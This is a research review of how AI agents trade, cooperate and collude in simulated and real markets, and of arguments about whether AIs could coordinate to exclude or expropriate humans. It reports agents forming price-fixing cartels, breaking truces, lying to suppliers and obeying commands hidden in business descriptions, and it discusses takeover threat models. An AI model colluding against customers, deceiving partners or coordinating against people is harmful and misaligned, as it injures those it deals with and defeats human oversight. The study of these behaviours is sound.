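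In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents gave each other energy 86 times. About 30 of these transfers saved an agent that didn't have enough energy to cover its next daily charge. Borrowers also repaid 18 short loans. In half of these worlds, the elected leader decided who worked on the puzzles, and some agents there traded votes for work. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, but puzzles went unassigned on fewer days than when a program assigned them at random. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, and then gave all three puzzles to others. It later wrote to that agent and admitted breaking the promise.

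The 86 transfers totaled only about 135 units of energy, or 4 percent of what the agents started with or earned. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers, and the average agent lasted about 11 of the 25 days.

Scarcity seems to have mattered more than the wording of the instructions. Removing the sentence about surviving barely changed how often agents rescued each other. But in four worlds where energy no longer affected survival, agents transferred energy only once, compared with 41 times in matched worlds. In a single world without puzzles, agents talked and held elections but never gave each other energy, even though they had some left.

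These results fit the classical argument that trade doesn't need a common purpose, but they don't show that the agents were selfish. When one agent dropped out, there was more work for the rest, so a selfish agent would rescue another only if it expected something in return. The rescuers may have expected that, or they may have been generous because they were all copies of a model trained to be helpful.

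### Trading on behalf of people

Agents that represent different people have a clearer reason to trade. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent had to find the restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. The researchers mainly measured how much customers gained, meaning the value of what they wanted minus what they paid.

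GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible result when they were shown the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still beat a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu without checking for things like parking.

Most of the losses came from poor judgment. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. Customers' gains also fell when agents saw 100 search results instead of 3, by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Some models also sent their customers' money to businesses that hid commands in their descriptions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may shop better.

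In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the goods were real. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then haggled without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. On average, the employees rated the deals as about equally fair to both sides, and 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. This is good evidence of mutual gain, since people mostly sold things they no longer wanted to people who did want them. (One agent did buy its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.)

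Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent didn't rate their deals as less fair. The two models still traded, though their unequal ability changed who got more of the gains. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its sales, or on what it earned or paid after allowing for higher asking prices.

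Neither market tested whether agents keep agreements when they could profit by breaking them. The Microsoft simulation processed every payment, and Anthropic's employees met in person to swap goods. At the time, Claude also behaved little like a determined rival. When Anthropic let it run a small office shop earlier in 2025, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts. More recent models have bargained much harder.

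### Agreements against customers

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final account balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in it in July 2026. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

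Сизов (2026) reported in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that all three models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, and asked it to penalize or disqualify Opus.

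Suppose all buyers go to the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each model makes 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or about 21.7 cents for every bottle the three sell. If Sol charges a cent less, it makes 64 cents on every bottle until the others respond. Once they match its price, each model makes about 21.3 cents. Matching a price cut is therefore far too mild a punishment to deter one, because Sol almost triples its profit for a while and then makes less than half a cent a bottle less than it did at $2.15.

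Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and deals to divide the products.

The models' instructions may partly explain the broken truces. Сизов described each model's mission as earning more money than the other models. If a model's only goal is to outrank the others, a price floor that raises everyone's profit equally does not help it, but agreeing to one and then undercutting it might. The broken truces may therefore be evidence that models pursue the goal they are given, rather than evidence of a natural tendency to betray each other.

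Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four Arena games in September in which none of the three models colluded. The earlier Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. All three models still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35 and the current supplier had refused the lower price.

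Models can also differ in how often they collude because some talk to their rivals more. In other simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages, so it had more chances to make a deal. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, every model tested used a message channel to form a cartel, without any suggestion that it should. Some groups took turns making the profitable trades.

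A cartel shows that agents with separate interests can reach a deal that suits them all. Unlike the trades in Project Deal, a cartel benefits its members by overcharging customers.

### Copies and mixtures of models

Copies of one model might collude simply because they think alike. If so, a market that mixes different models should be more competitive. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with four sellers, each run by a small model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee told every agent to maximize its own firm's profit over the long run. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. Lee tried 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, and measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured.

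The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximize the sellers' total profit was 2.05. Lee's demand formula implies that moving from the first price to the second would raise the sellers' combined profit by about 0.48 a period but cost buyers more, about 0.66.

When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit with Claude, 72 percent with Gemini and 24 percent with DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

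Mixing models had no significant effect on collusion overall. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they contained, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling.

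Gemini set high prices, but Claude and DeepSeek gained more from them because they charged a few cents less and took some of Gemini's customers. This is a milder form of what Sol did to Opus. Gemini usually tolerated the undercutting. Once prices had settled, it cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

Lee also describes an experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired sellers run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so agents don't need to be copies of each other to cooperate against buyers. But every seller in these experiments pursued its own profit, so the results can't show what happens when the goals vary.

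### Changing what the agents want

A few experiments vary the agents' goals. The early ones gave agents a common resource to share. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment, most models of the time soon used up resources such as a simulated fishery. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) used a similar setting to compare how long groups survived when their instructions made the agents all altruistic, all selfish, or half of each.

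Altruistic groups did best when the resource grew back slowly, but mixed groups did better when it grew back quickly. When the resource was plentiful, some altruists took so little that they starved, and groups of smaller models often lasted longer when they were selfish. Altruistic goals therefore helped most where one selfish agent could do the most harm.

This experiment comes close to testing the role of shared goals, but a model that plays an altruist for one game may not have an altruist's goals. If it shares because it was instructed to be generous, that is evidence of obedience, and we still don't know whether it would share if that meant giving up something it had long wanted.

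Instructions don't always control behavior either. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, telling agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rule did. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, agents withheld information despite their instructions.

Training may have a deeper effect than prompting. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that altered versions of models cooperated in systematically different ways from the originals. Two agents with the same prompt can therefore behave quite differently if their training differs.

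*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) looked for the opposite problem, that agents with separate interests may all behave alike. The study put 540 agents from three model families (Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova) in groups of four that drew supplies from a common store for eight periods. Some agents only read a description of the payoffs. Others had their own account, paid 20 from it each period, and dropped out permanently if it was empty. Afterward, each agent said how much it would draw, given each amount the others might draw.

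In each family, between 92 and 100 percent of the agents gave the same kind of cooperative answer, and none of the 540 agents was a free rider. About 30 percent of people free ride in comparable experiments. Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents with accounts went bankrupt by cooperating, although they could have avoided this by taking more, without hurting anyone else.

The experiment's main flaw, which Downes and colleagues acknowledge, is that the store always granted requests in full and could never collapse, so no agent could gain at another's expense. This makes the absence of free riders less surprising. Downes and colleagues argue that language models learn to predict what people do without having interests of their own, and so follow the cooperative script that the situation suggests. But the agents may also have misjudged how much they needed, or given the typical answer for their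 model.

Other results suggest that newer models don't always cooperate. Downes and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that reasoning models became free riders in games where each player could contribute to a common fund, and a 2026 finding about groups of models. In the 2026 work, groups of newer models produced worse outcomes than groups of older ones when the models put individual gain ahead of group benefit. Better reasoning may just make a model better at pursuing whatever goal it is given.

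### What a better test would vary

Two agents built on the same model have learned from the same data, so they may share most of their dispositions, including habits of fairness or honesty, even if one has instructions to plant forests and the other to build telescopes. If they trade peacefully, those shared habits may be the reason. If two different models fail to cooperate, the cause may be a difference in ability or style rather than in goals.

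An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the goals and the models independently. The table shows where existing experiments fit, based on the goals in the agents' instructions.

| Goals | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | All-altruist groups; Yadav and colleagues | None of those above |
| **Compatible** | Zhang and Shang; Lee's single-model markets; Project Deal with only Opus | Lee's mixed markets; Project Deal with Opus and Haiku; the September Arena games |
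| **Strictly opposed** | None of those above | None of those above |

Filling in this table would require agents with lasting goals, and more prompts wouldn't be enough to create them. Researchers could train versions of one model to pursue different goals in a simulated world, then do the same with another developer's model. Hao and Ho trained models only briefly, which suggests that this need not be expensive. Researchers would then have to check that each version still pursued its goal in unfamiliar tasks, after other training, and when a prompt gave it an easy reason to stop.

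The forest and telescope goals would suit the compatible pair, and the lake goals would suit the opposed pair. In the pair with a shared goal, both agents could want as much forest as possible, no matter who plants it. All the agents would need similar abilities, because Project Deal showed that a stronger model gets better terms.

The agents would also need something real to gain or lose. Downes and colleagues recommend that agents be able to take only what is in the store, and that the store be allowed to collapse. They also recommend a comparison group that sees the same numbers without suffering the consequences, and another with more varied personalities. An experiment that tests the sharing of improvements as well as trade should let agents make discoveries that permanently raise their output, and let them sell, give away or hide those discoveries.

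The experimenters could then change one condition at a time, such as whether a lead lasts, whether a court enforces contracts, or whether the agents know when the game will end. Knowing when the game will end matters even for current models. In Downes and colleagues' experiment, Claude agents without accounts of their own suddenly took about 18 units more in the final period than in the middle of the game.

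Several results need separate measurements:

- how much the agents trade, and how much better off each is than if it had worked alone
- what fraction of their discoveries they share, how quickly, and whether they hold back the most valuable ones
- whether prices and improvements spread to every agent or stay within small groups
- what happens to outsiders, such as customers, who have no say in the agents' deals

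If trade required shared goals, the forest and telescope agents would make few deals even when courts were reliable and no lead could last. If lasting leads were the main obstacle, the agents would trade freely in every version but hide their best discoveries when a lead could last.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the September Arena, which had four games. Agents in the same group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation. If groups of one kind shared an important discovery half the time and groups of another kind shared it 70 percent of the time, researchers would need about 93 groups of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing all six combinations of goals and models in the table would take about 560 groups, and varying the courts or the length of the game would take more.

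## Would it be one economy, and who would be in it?

AI systems might trade heavily and still not form one economy. They might split into blocs that rarely deal with each other, or leave some agents out altogether, including people.

### What joins markets into one

Economists often judge whether two markets have joined by comparing prices. Suppose an hour of computing costs $2 in one group of AI systems and $3 in another. If trading between the groups adds 20 cents an hour, traders will buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one until the prices differ by no more than 20 cents. If trading adds $1.50 an hour, the $1 gap can last indefinitely.

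Common standards make it easier for different AI systems to trade with each other. If each of 100 systems has its own format for offers and payments, linking every pair takes 4,950 translators, but with a shared format each system needs only one. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues recommend open standards that let agents from any developer find each other, negotiate and pay. They expect "walled gardens" without such standards. Hadfield and Koh write that agents of one type may work best with others of the same type, so buyers may choose the type their partners already use.

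Enforceable contracts matter too. Suppose a deal earns B 3 if A performs and costs B 20 if A cheats. B should accept only if the chance of cheating is below 3 in 23, or about 13 percent. A court that both accept might keep the chance well below that. If A is a stranger from another bloc, the deal might be too risky at any price A would offer. Blocs may therefore form around courts or methods of inspecting code, even when their members want very different things. Hadfield and Koh note that before modern regulation existed, medieval merchants enforced many deals through private clubs and records of past behavior.

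Finally, a partner has to be worth the effort of dealing with it. An AI that works 10,000 times as fast as a person could do about five years of full-time human work while it waits an hour for a person to reply. It could do other jobs in the meantime, but the gain from comparative advantage might still be too small to justify explaining the task and checking the result.

Markets could also shrink because firms absorb them. Hadfield and Koh argue that the usual limits on a firm's size, such as slow communication and workers who shirk, seem to come from human nature and may not apply to AI. In a 2023 model they describe, the cost of keeping many different abilities in one firm falls gradually, but the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones, each spanning many industries. Improvements would spread easily inside such firms, though perhaps not between them.

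### A model in which trade must double its value

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which trade can break down even though nobody is hostile or breaks a promise. In the simplest version, A and B share a fixed stock of money, and each divides its spending between its own products and the other's in proportions that never change. A dollar that A spends on its own products gives A a utility of *a* and stays with A. A dollar that A spends on B's products gives A a utility of *b* but goes to B, and A gets it back only when B buys something from A.

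If A spends a fraction *p* of its money on B, and B spends a fraction *q* on A, then in the long run A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of the money. With one dollar in total, A's average utility per period is

*q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This increases with *p* only if *q*(*b* − *a*) is greater than *a*, so *b* must be more than (1 + 1/*q*) times *a*. Even if B spends all its money on A, *b* must be more than twice *a*. If B spends half its money on A, *b* must be more than three times *a*, and if B spends a tenth, more than eleven times. The same test applies to B. Cai and colleagues prove that neither buys from the other in any equilibrium unless each can at least double what it gets from a dollar by doing so. Even then, not trading remains an equilibrium.

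The doubling comes from how long A waits to reuse a dollar when B spends everything on A. If A spends the dollar on itself, A can spend it again next period. If A spends it on B, it takes an extra period to return. A can then spend it only half as often, so it has to get twice as much each time to do as well.

Smaller gains from trade can still be worth something. Suppose each agent gets 10 from a dollar spent on itself and 18 from a dollar spent on the other agent, and they start with 50 cents each. The table shows their long-run averages if each spends all its money either on itself or on the other agent.

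| | B buys from A | B buys from itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys from B** | 9 each | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A buys from itself** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | 5 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both AI systems would gain from trading, but each would rather sell without buying, because it would then collect all the money. A contract that required each to spend as much with the other as it received from it would solve the problem.

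Several assumptions make hoarding money so attractive. The strangest is that an agent needs money even to work for itself, so one that runs out gets nothing. In the earlier example of compute and robots, A and B could always work for themselves without trading. Trade still made both better off, raising A's output by about 8 percent and B's by 17 percent, though these gains were far short of doubling.

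Cai and colleagues also hold constant how much utility a dollar buys. In a real market, if A collected most of the money, B's prices would fall until A had a strong reason to buy from B. Hume described this in 1752, arguing that a country couldn't pile up gold forever because its prices would rise and its people would buy more from abroad.

Finally, the agents in the model are infinitely patient. If A valued the next period at δ times this one, and B still spent everything on A, A would buy whenever *b* was at least (1 + δ) times *a*. With δ at 0.5, a 50 percent improvement would be enough for A to buy. A patient agent cares more about keeping its money, so patience makes trade harder here, as it did when a fight could win a lasting advantage.

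The paper's title comes from a version with two powerful agents and two weak ones. Cai and colleagues assume that a dollar always buys more from a powerful agent, whoever spends it, so the powerful agents never buy from the weak ones. Any money the weak agents spent on the powerful ones would never return, so the weak agents buy only from each other or themselves and gain nothing from superintelligence.

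But that assumption rules out comparative advantage. A weak seller can normally cut its price until its work is as good a bargain as anyone else's. The economy would split as the model predicts only if something stopped the price from falling far enough, for example if dealing with the weak seller cost more than its work was worth.

The model is more convincing about how agents choose among partners. Suppose A, B and C each get 1 unit of value from a dollar spent on either of the others' products and nothing from their own. If A buys only from B, B only from C, and C only from A, each holds a third of the money on average. A can do better by buying from C, its own customer. The money then circulates between A and C, who hold half each, and B ends up with nothing. In another example, an agent buys from a supplier that offers 1 unit per dollar instead of one that offers 9.8, because the first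 spends 50 percent of its money on the agent and the second spends 1 percent.

Agents might therefore form small trading circles whatever their long-run goals. These circles aren't inevitable, since the three agents are also in equilibrium if each splits its spending equally between the other two.

### Two humans and an AI

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two humans, H1 and H2, and an AI. There is one unit of wealth. Only the agent that holds it can buy anything or work for itself, and a buyer pays the whole unit to the seller. The table shows how much the buyer gets from each purchase.

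| Buyer | From H1 | From H2 | From the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | – | 5 | 100 |
| **H2** | 100 | – | 80 |
| **AI** | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

The AI does best by always working for itself, so it never spends the wealth on a human. If H1 buys from the AI, it gets 100 once and nothing afterward. If H1 buys from H2, and H2 buys from H1 in the next period, H1 gets 5 every other period. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

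5 + 5δ² + 5δ⁴ + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

which is more than 100 only if δ is above about 0.975. At 0.99, it is worth 251. H2 prefers to buy from H1 at any discount factor, because even a single purchase gives it 100 instead of 80. So if H1 is patient enough, the two humans trade only with each other, although H1 would get 20 times as much from a single purchase from the AI.

Yang and colleagues present this as the humans' best strategy, but the example also suggests why people might disagree about dealing with AI. At a discount factor of 0.9, trading with H2 is worth only 26 to H1, so H1 gains 74 by buying from the AI instead. H2 then loses future sales worth 474. A community in this position might want to forbid the purchase, or pay H1 to refuse it.

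The numbers in this example are invented. Also, an AI that wanted nothing from people would have little reason to accept their money. The example makes more sense if the wealth is land or a power plant, which both humans and the AI need to produce anything. People could then lose their place in the economy through voluntary sales, without anyone breaking a rule.

### Could AI systems agree to leave people out?

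In a comment in his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had overlooked the main danger of a collective takeoff. The AIs could together pull far ahead of people, even if none pulled far ahead of the others. He thought that unless they had innate drives to value people, they could easily agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system", and every AI would gain. Hanson replied that the AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be "far from easy" to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions.

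In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks AIs could cooperate without people. He argues in point 34 that humans can't join the agreements superintelligences make with each other, partly because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In point 35, he expects plans to keep AIs in check by setting them against each other to fail once the AIs can reason about each other's code, because they could then act together as if they were one agent.

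He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many comparable AIs, but argue that if there were, two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that people own most of the Earth. Seeing one AI take human property would not make the other fear for its own, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The AIs might inspect each other's minds or build a successor they both trust, but people couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

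Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. They predict that the mice would not stay in charge for long, but they don't try to say how the humans would take over.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson instead compared people to retirees choosing a foreign country, who would care more about whether its people obey the law than about their values. If robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably off their property even with no useful skills to sell. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that strangers need only be similar enough to use tools such as trade, contracts and treaties. *Chalmers Reply #2* repeats his advice to make the division between "them" and "us" less prominent than other divisions.

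But Hanson didn't expect AIs to enforce every old property right. In "Two Visions of Heritage", a post from the 2008 debate, he wrote that future people wouldn't enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients". He thought they would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves, and that even a tiny fraction of the future's vast wealth would be plenty for unproductive ancients to survive on. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system. This is a difficult question for Hanson, because AIs that could cancel some human claims without endangering their own might be able to cancel the rest.

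*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) takes a position between these two. It responds partly to the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future*, which expects a variety of AIs to check and balance each other as the branches of the American government do. The post compares people living among AIs to cats living among humans. Cats have persuaded humans to feed them and pay for their medical care, but humans also coordinate to spay cats, and cats can't influence that decision. The post concludes that checks and balances among AIs would at best leave people in a precarious position.

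### Can a rule exclude only one group?

Hanson's argument depends on whether an AI that helps rob people has reason to fear being robbed next. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and several equal AI systems own the rest and could seize people's share and divide it evenly. If the AIs do nothing, they keep 1 − *h*. If they seize people's share, they own everything, but the precedent gives each AI a probability *r* of later losing all it has. Ignoring the cost of the seizure and any lost trade with people, an AI that maximizes its expected wealth supports the seizure if 1 − *r* is greater than 1 − *h*, which means *r* is less than *h*.

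| Share of wealth that people own | AIs gain from a seizure if the risk to each is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% |

So fear of the precedent protects people much better when they own a small share, and would do little for them if they still owned nearly everything. A small share could still make people rich. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1 percent, they would own ten times as much as everyone owns today. The dangerous period would be when AIs were powerful but still owned very little. Giving AIs property rights early, as Salib and Goldstein propose, might shorten that period.

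The size of *r* depends partly on which rule the AIs use to exclude people. People have taken eggs from hens for thousands of years without making their neighbors fear for their own property, because a rule that excludes hens can't apply to the neighbors. A rule that excludes biological creatures might be equally safe for AIs. But Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving people out were that they would be slow, defenseless and unproductive, and an AI could become all three compared with its successors. If the AIs excluded whoever was too slow to be useful, every system that expected newer ones to overtake it would have reason to object.

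In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a similar argument from history. His example is Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. Niemöller began to resist when the Nazis extended that discrimination further than he expected, to Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi thinks AIs inside the property system would see the same danger in taking property from humans.

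Robbing people might also damage an AI's reputation with other AIs. Suppose 80 percent of AIs respect everyone's property, 10 percent respect only the property of other AIs, and 10 percent rob anyone they can. If one AI robs a person, the others can rule out that it respects everyone's property, so the chance that it would also rob them rises from 10 percent to 50. Now suppose 90 percent respect only the property of other AIs and 10 percent rob anyone they can. The other AIs learn nothing from the theft, and the chance stays at 10 percent. So respect for human property might last as long as most AIs expect it, then collapse quickly once enough of them stop expecting it.

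If B could read A's code, it wouldn't have to judge A by how A treats people. A could prove that it would rob humans but never B, and the two could write an agreement that protected B even after newer systems overtook B. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that can verify each other directly, while Hanson's is stronger for AIs that still rely on courts, reputation and precedent, as they probably would at first.

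Even a dependable legal system protects people only if those who hold most of the power keep supporting it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether that support comes from reasons any group of agents would share, such as the usefulness of stable institutions, or from human traits such as empathy and conformity. AIs might not have those traits to the same degree.

### Institutions in place of shared goals

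Tomašev and colleagues propose institutions for agents that don't share goals, as do Hadfield and Koh. The table lists what shared goals would provide and what these institutions would offer instead.

| With shared goals | With institutions |
|---|---|
| Agents have no reason to cheat each other | Registered identities, credentials and records of past behavior |
| Agents avoid harming each other | Legal liability, licenses and oversight |
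| Agents care how much the others get | Auctions in which everyone starts with the same budget |
| Agents work toward the same end | Payment for progress on an agreed mission |

Hadfield and Koh start with identity, because a court can't punish an agent it can't find. Even in ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or enforce contracts in court. An AI agent could register under a person or company that answers for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee, and AI agents are hard to predict.

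An agent could instead be held liable itself, as a corporation is, if it had assets that a court could seize. Suppose an agent could steal $10,000 with a 50% chance of getting caught, and would have to return the money and forfeit its own assets if caught. The threat would deter it only if those assets were worth at least $10,000. This kind of liability might therefore keep poor agents out of large deals, even if they were honest.

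Tomašev and colleagues describe how an agent could carry its reputation between markets. A marketplace would sign a digital statement that the agent had completed its deals. A later partner could check the signature but would still have to trust the marketplace. The agent could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget.

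These records are useful only if agents can't easily erase or fake them. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model in which agents can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived agents but can sometimes survive among those with medium-length lives. Hadfield and Koh also question whether an agent should be permanently blacklisted for breaking one contract, perhaps by accident.

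People would be too slow to watch every deal, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, a second set of systems could freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might also need licenses to work in fields such as law or finance, much as people do.

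To keep people with weaker agents from losing out, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. More capable agents might still bid better, and people without agents would need some other protection. But unlike an ordinary market, the scheme would let people buy things even if they had nothing to sell.

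A "mission economy" would pay agents for progress on a public goal, such as reducing pollution. An agent could work for the money without caring about the goal, but it might also find ways to collect the money without making progress. Tomašev and colleagues also propose passing payment back along chains of agents. If one agent solved a problem with a method from a second agent, which had relied on data from a third, all three would receive a share. This might encourage agents to share improvements, if someone could trace who contributed what.

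Some of these designs would divide the economy on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues use the word "permeability" for how much an agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, and worry that its failures could spread quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices that, according to Hadfield and Koh, wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Giving agents a separate currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could contain such failures. People may therefore have good reason not to want one economy, even though the separation would make it harder for prices and improvements to spread.

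The same institutions that let strangers trade can also keep some of them out. Tomašev and colleagues note that governments might outlaw deals with unregistered agents and revoke the credentials of those that break the rules. They also suggest that people could prove they are human to claim certain benefits, which would stop one person from collecting them under thousands of false identities. Whoever ran such a registry would decide who could take part, so people could use it to exclude dangerous AIs, and AIs could use it to exclude people if they ever controlled it.
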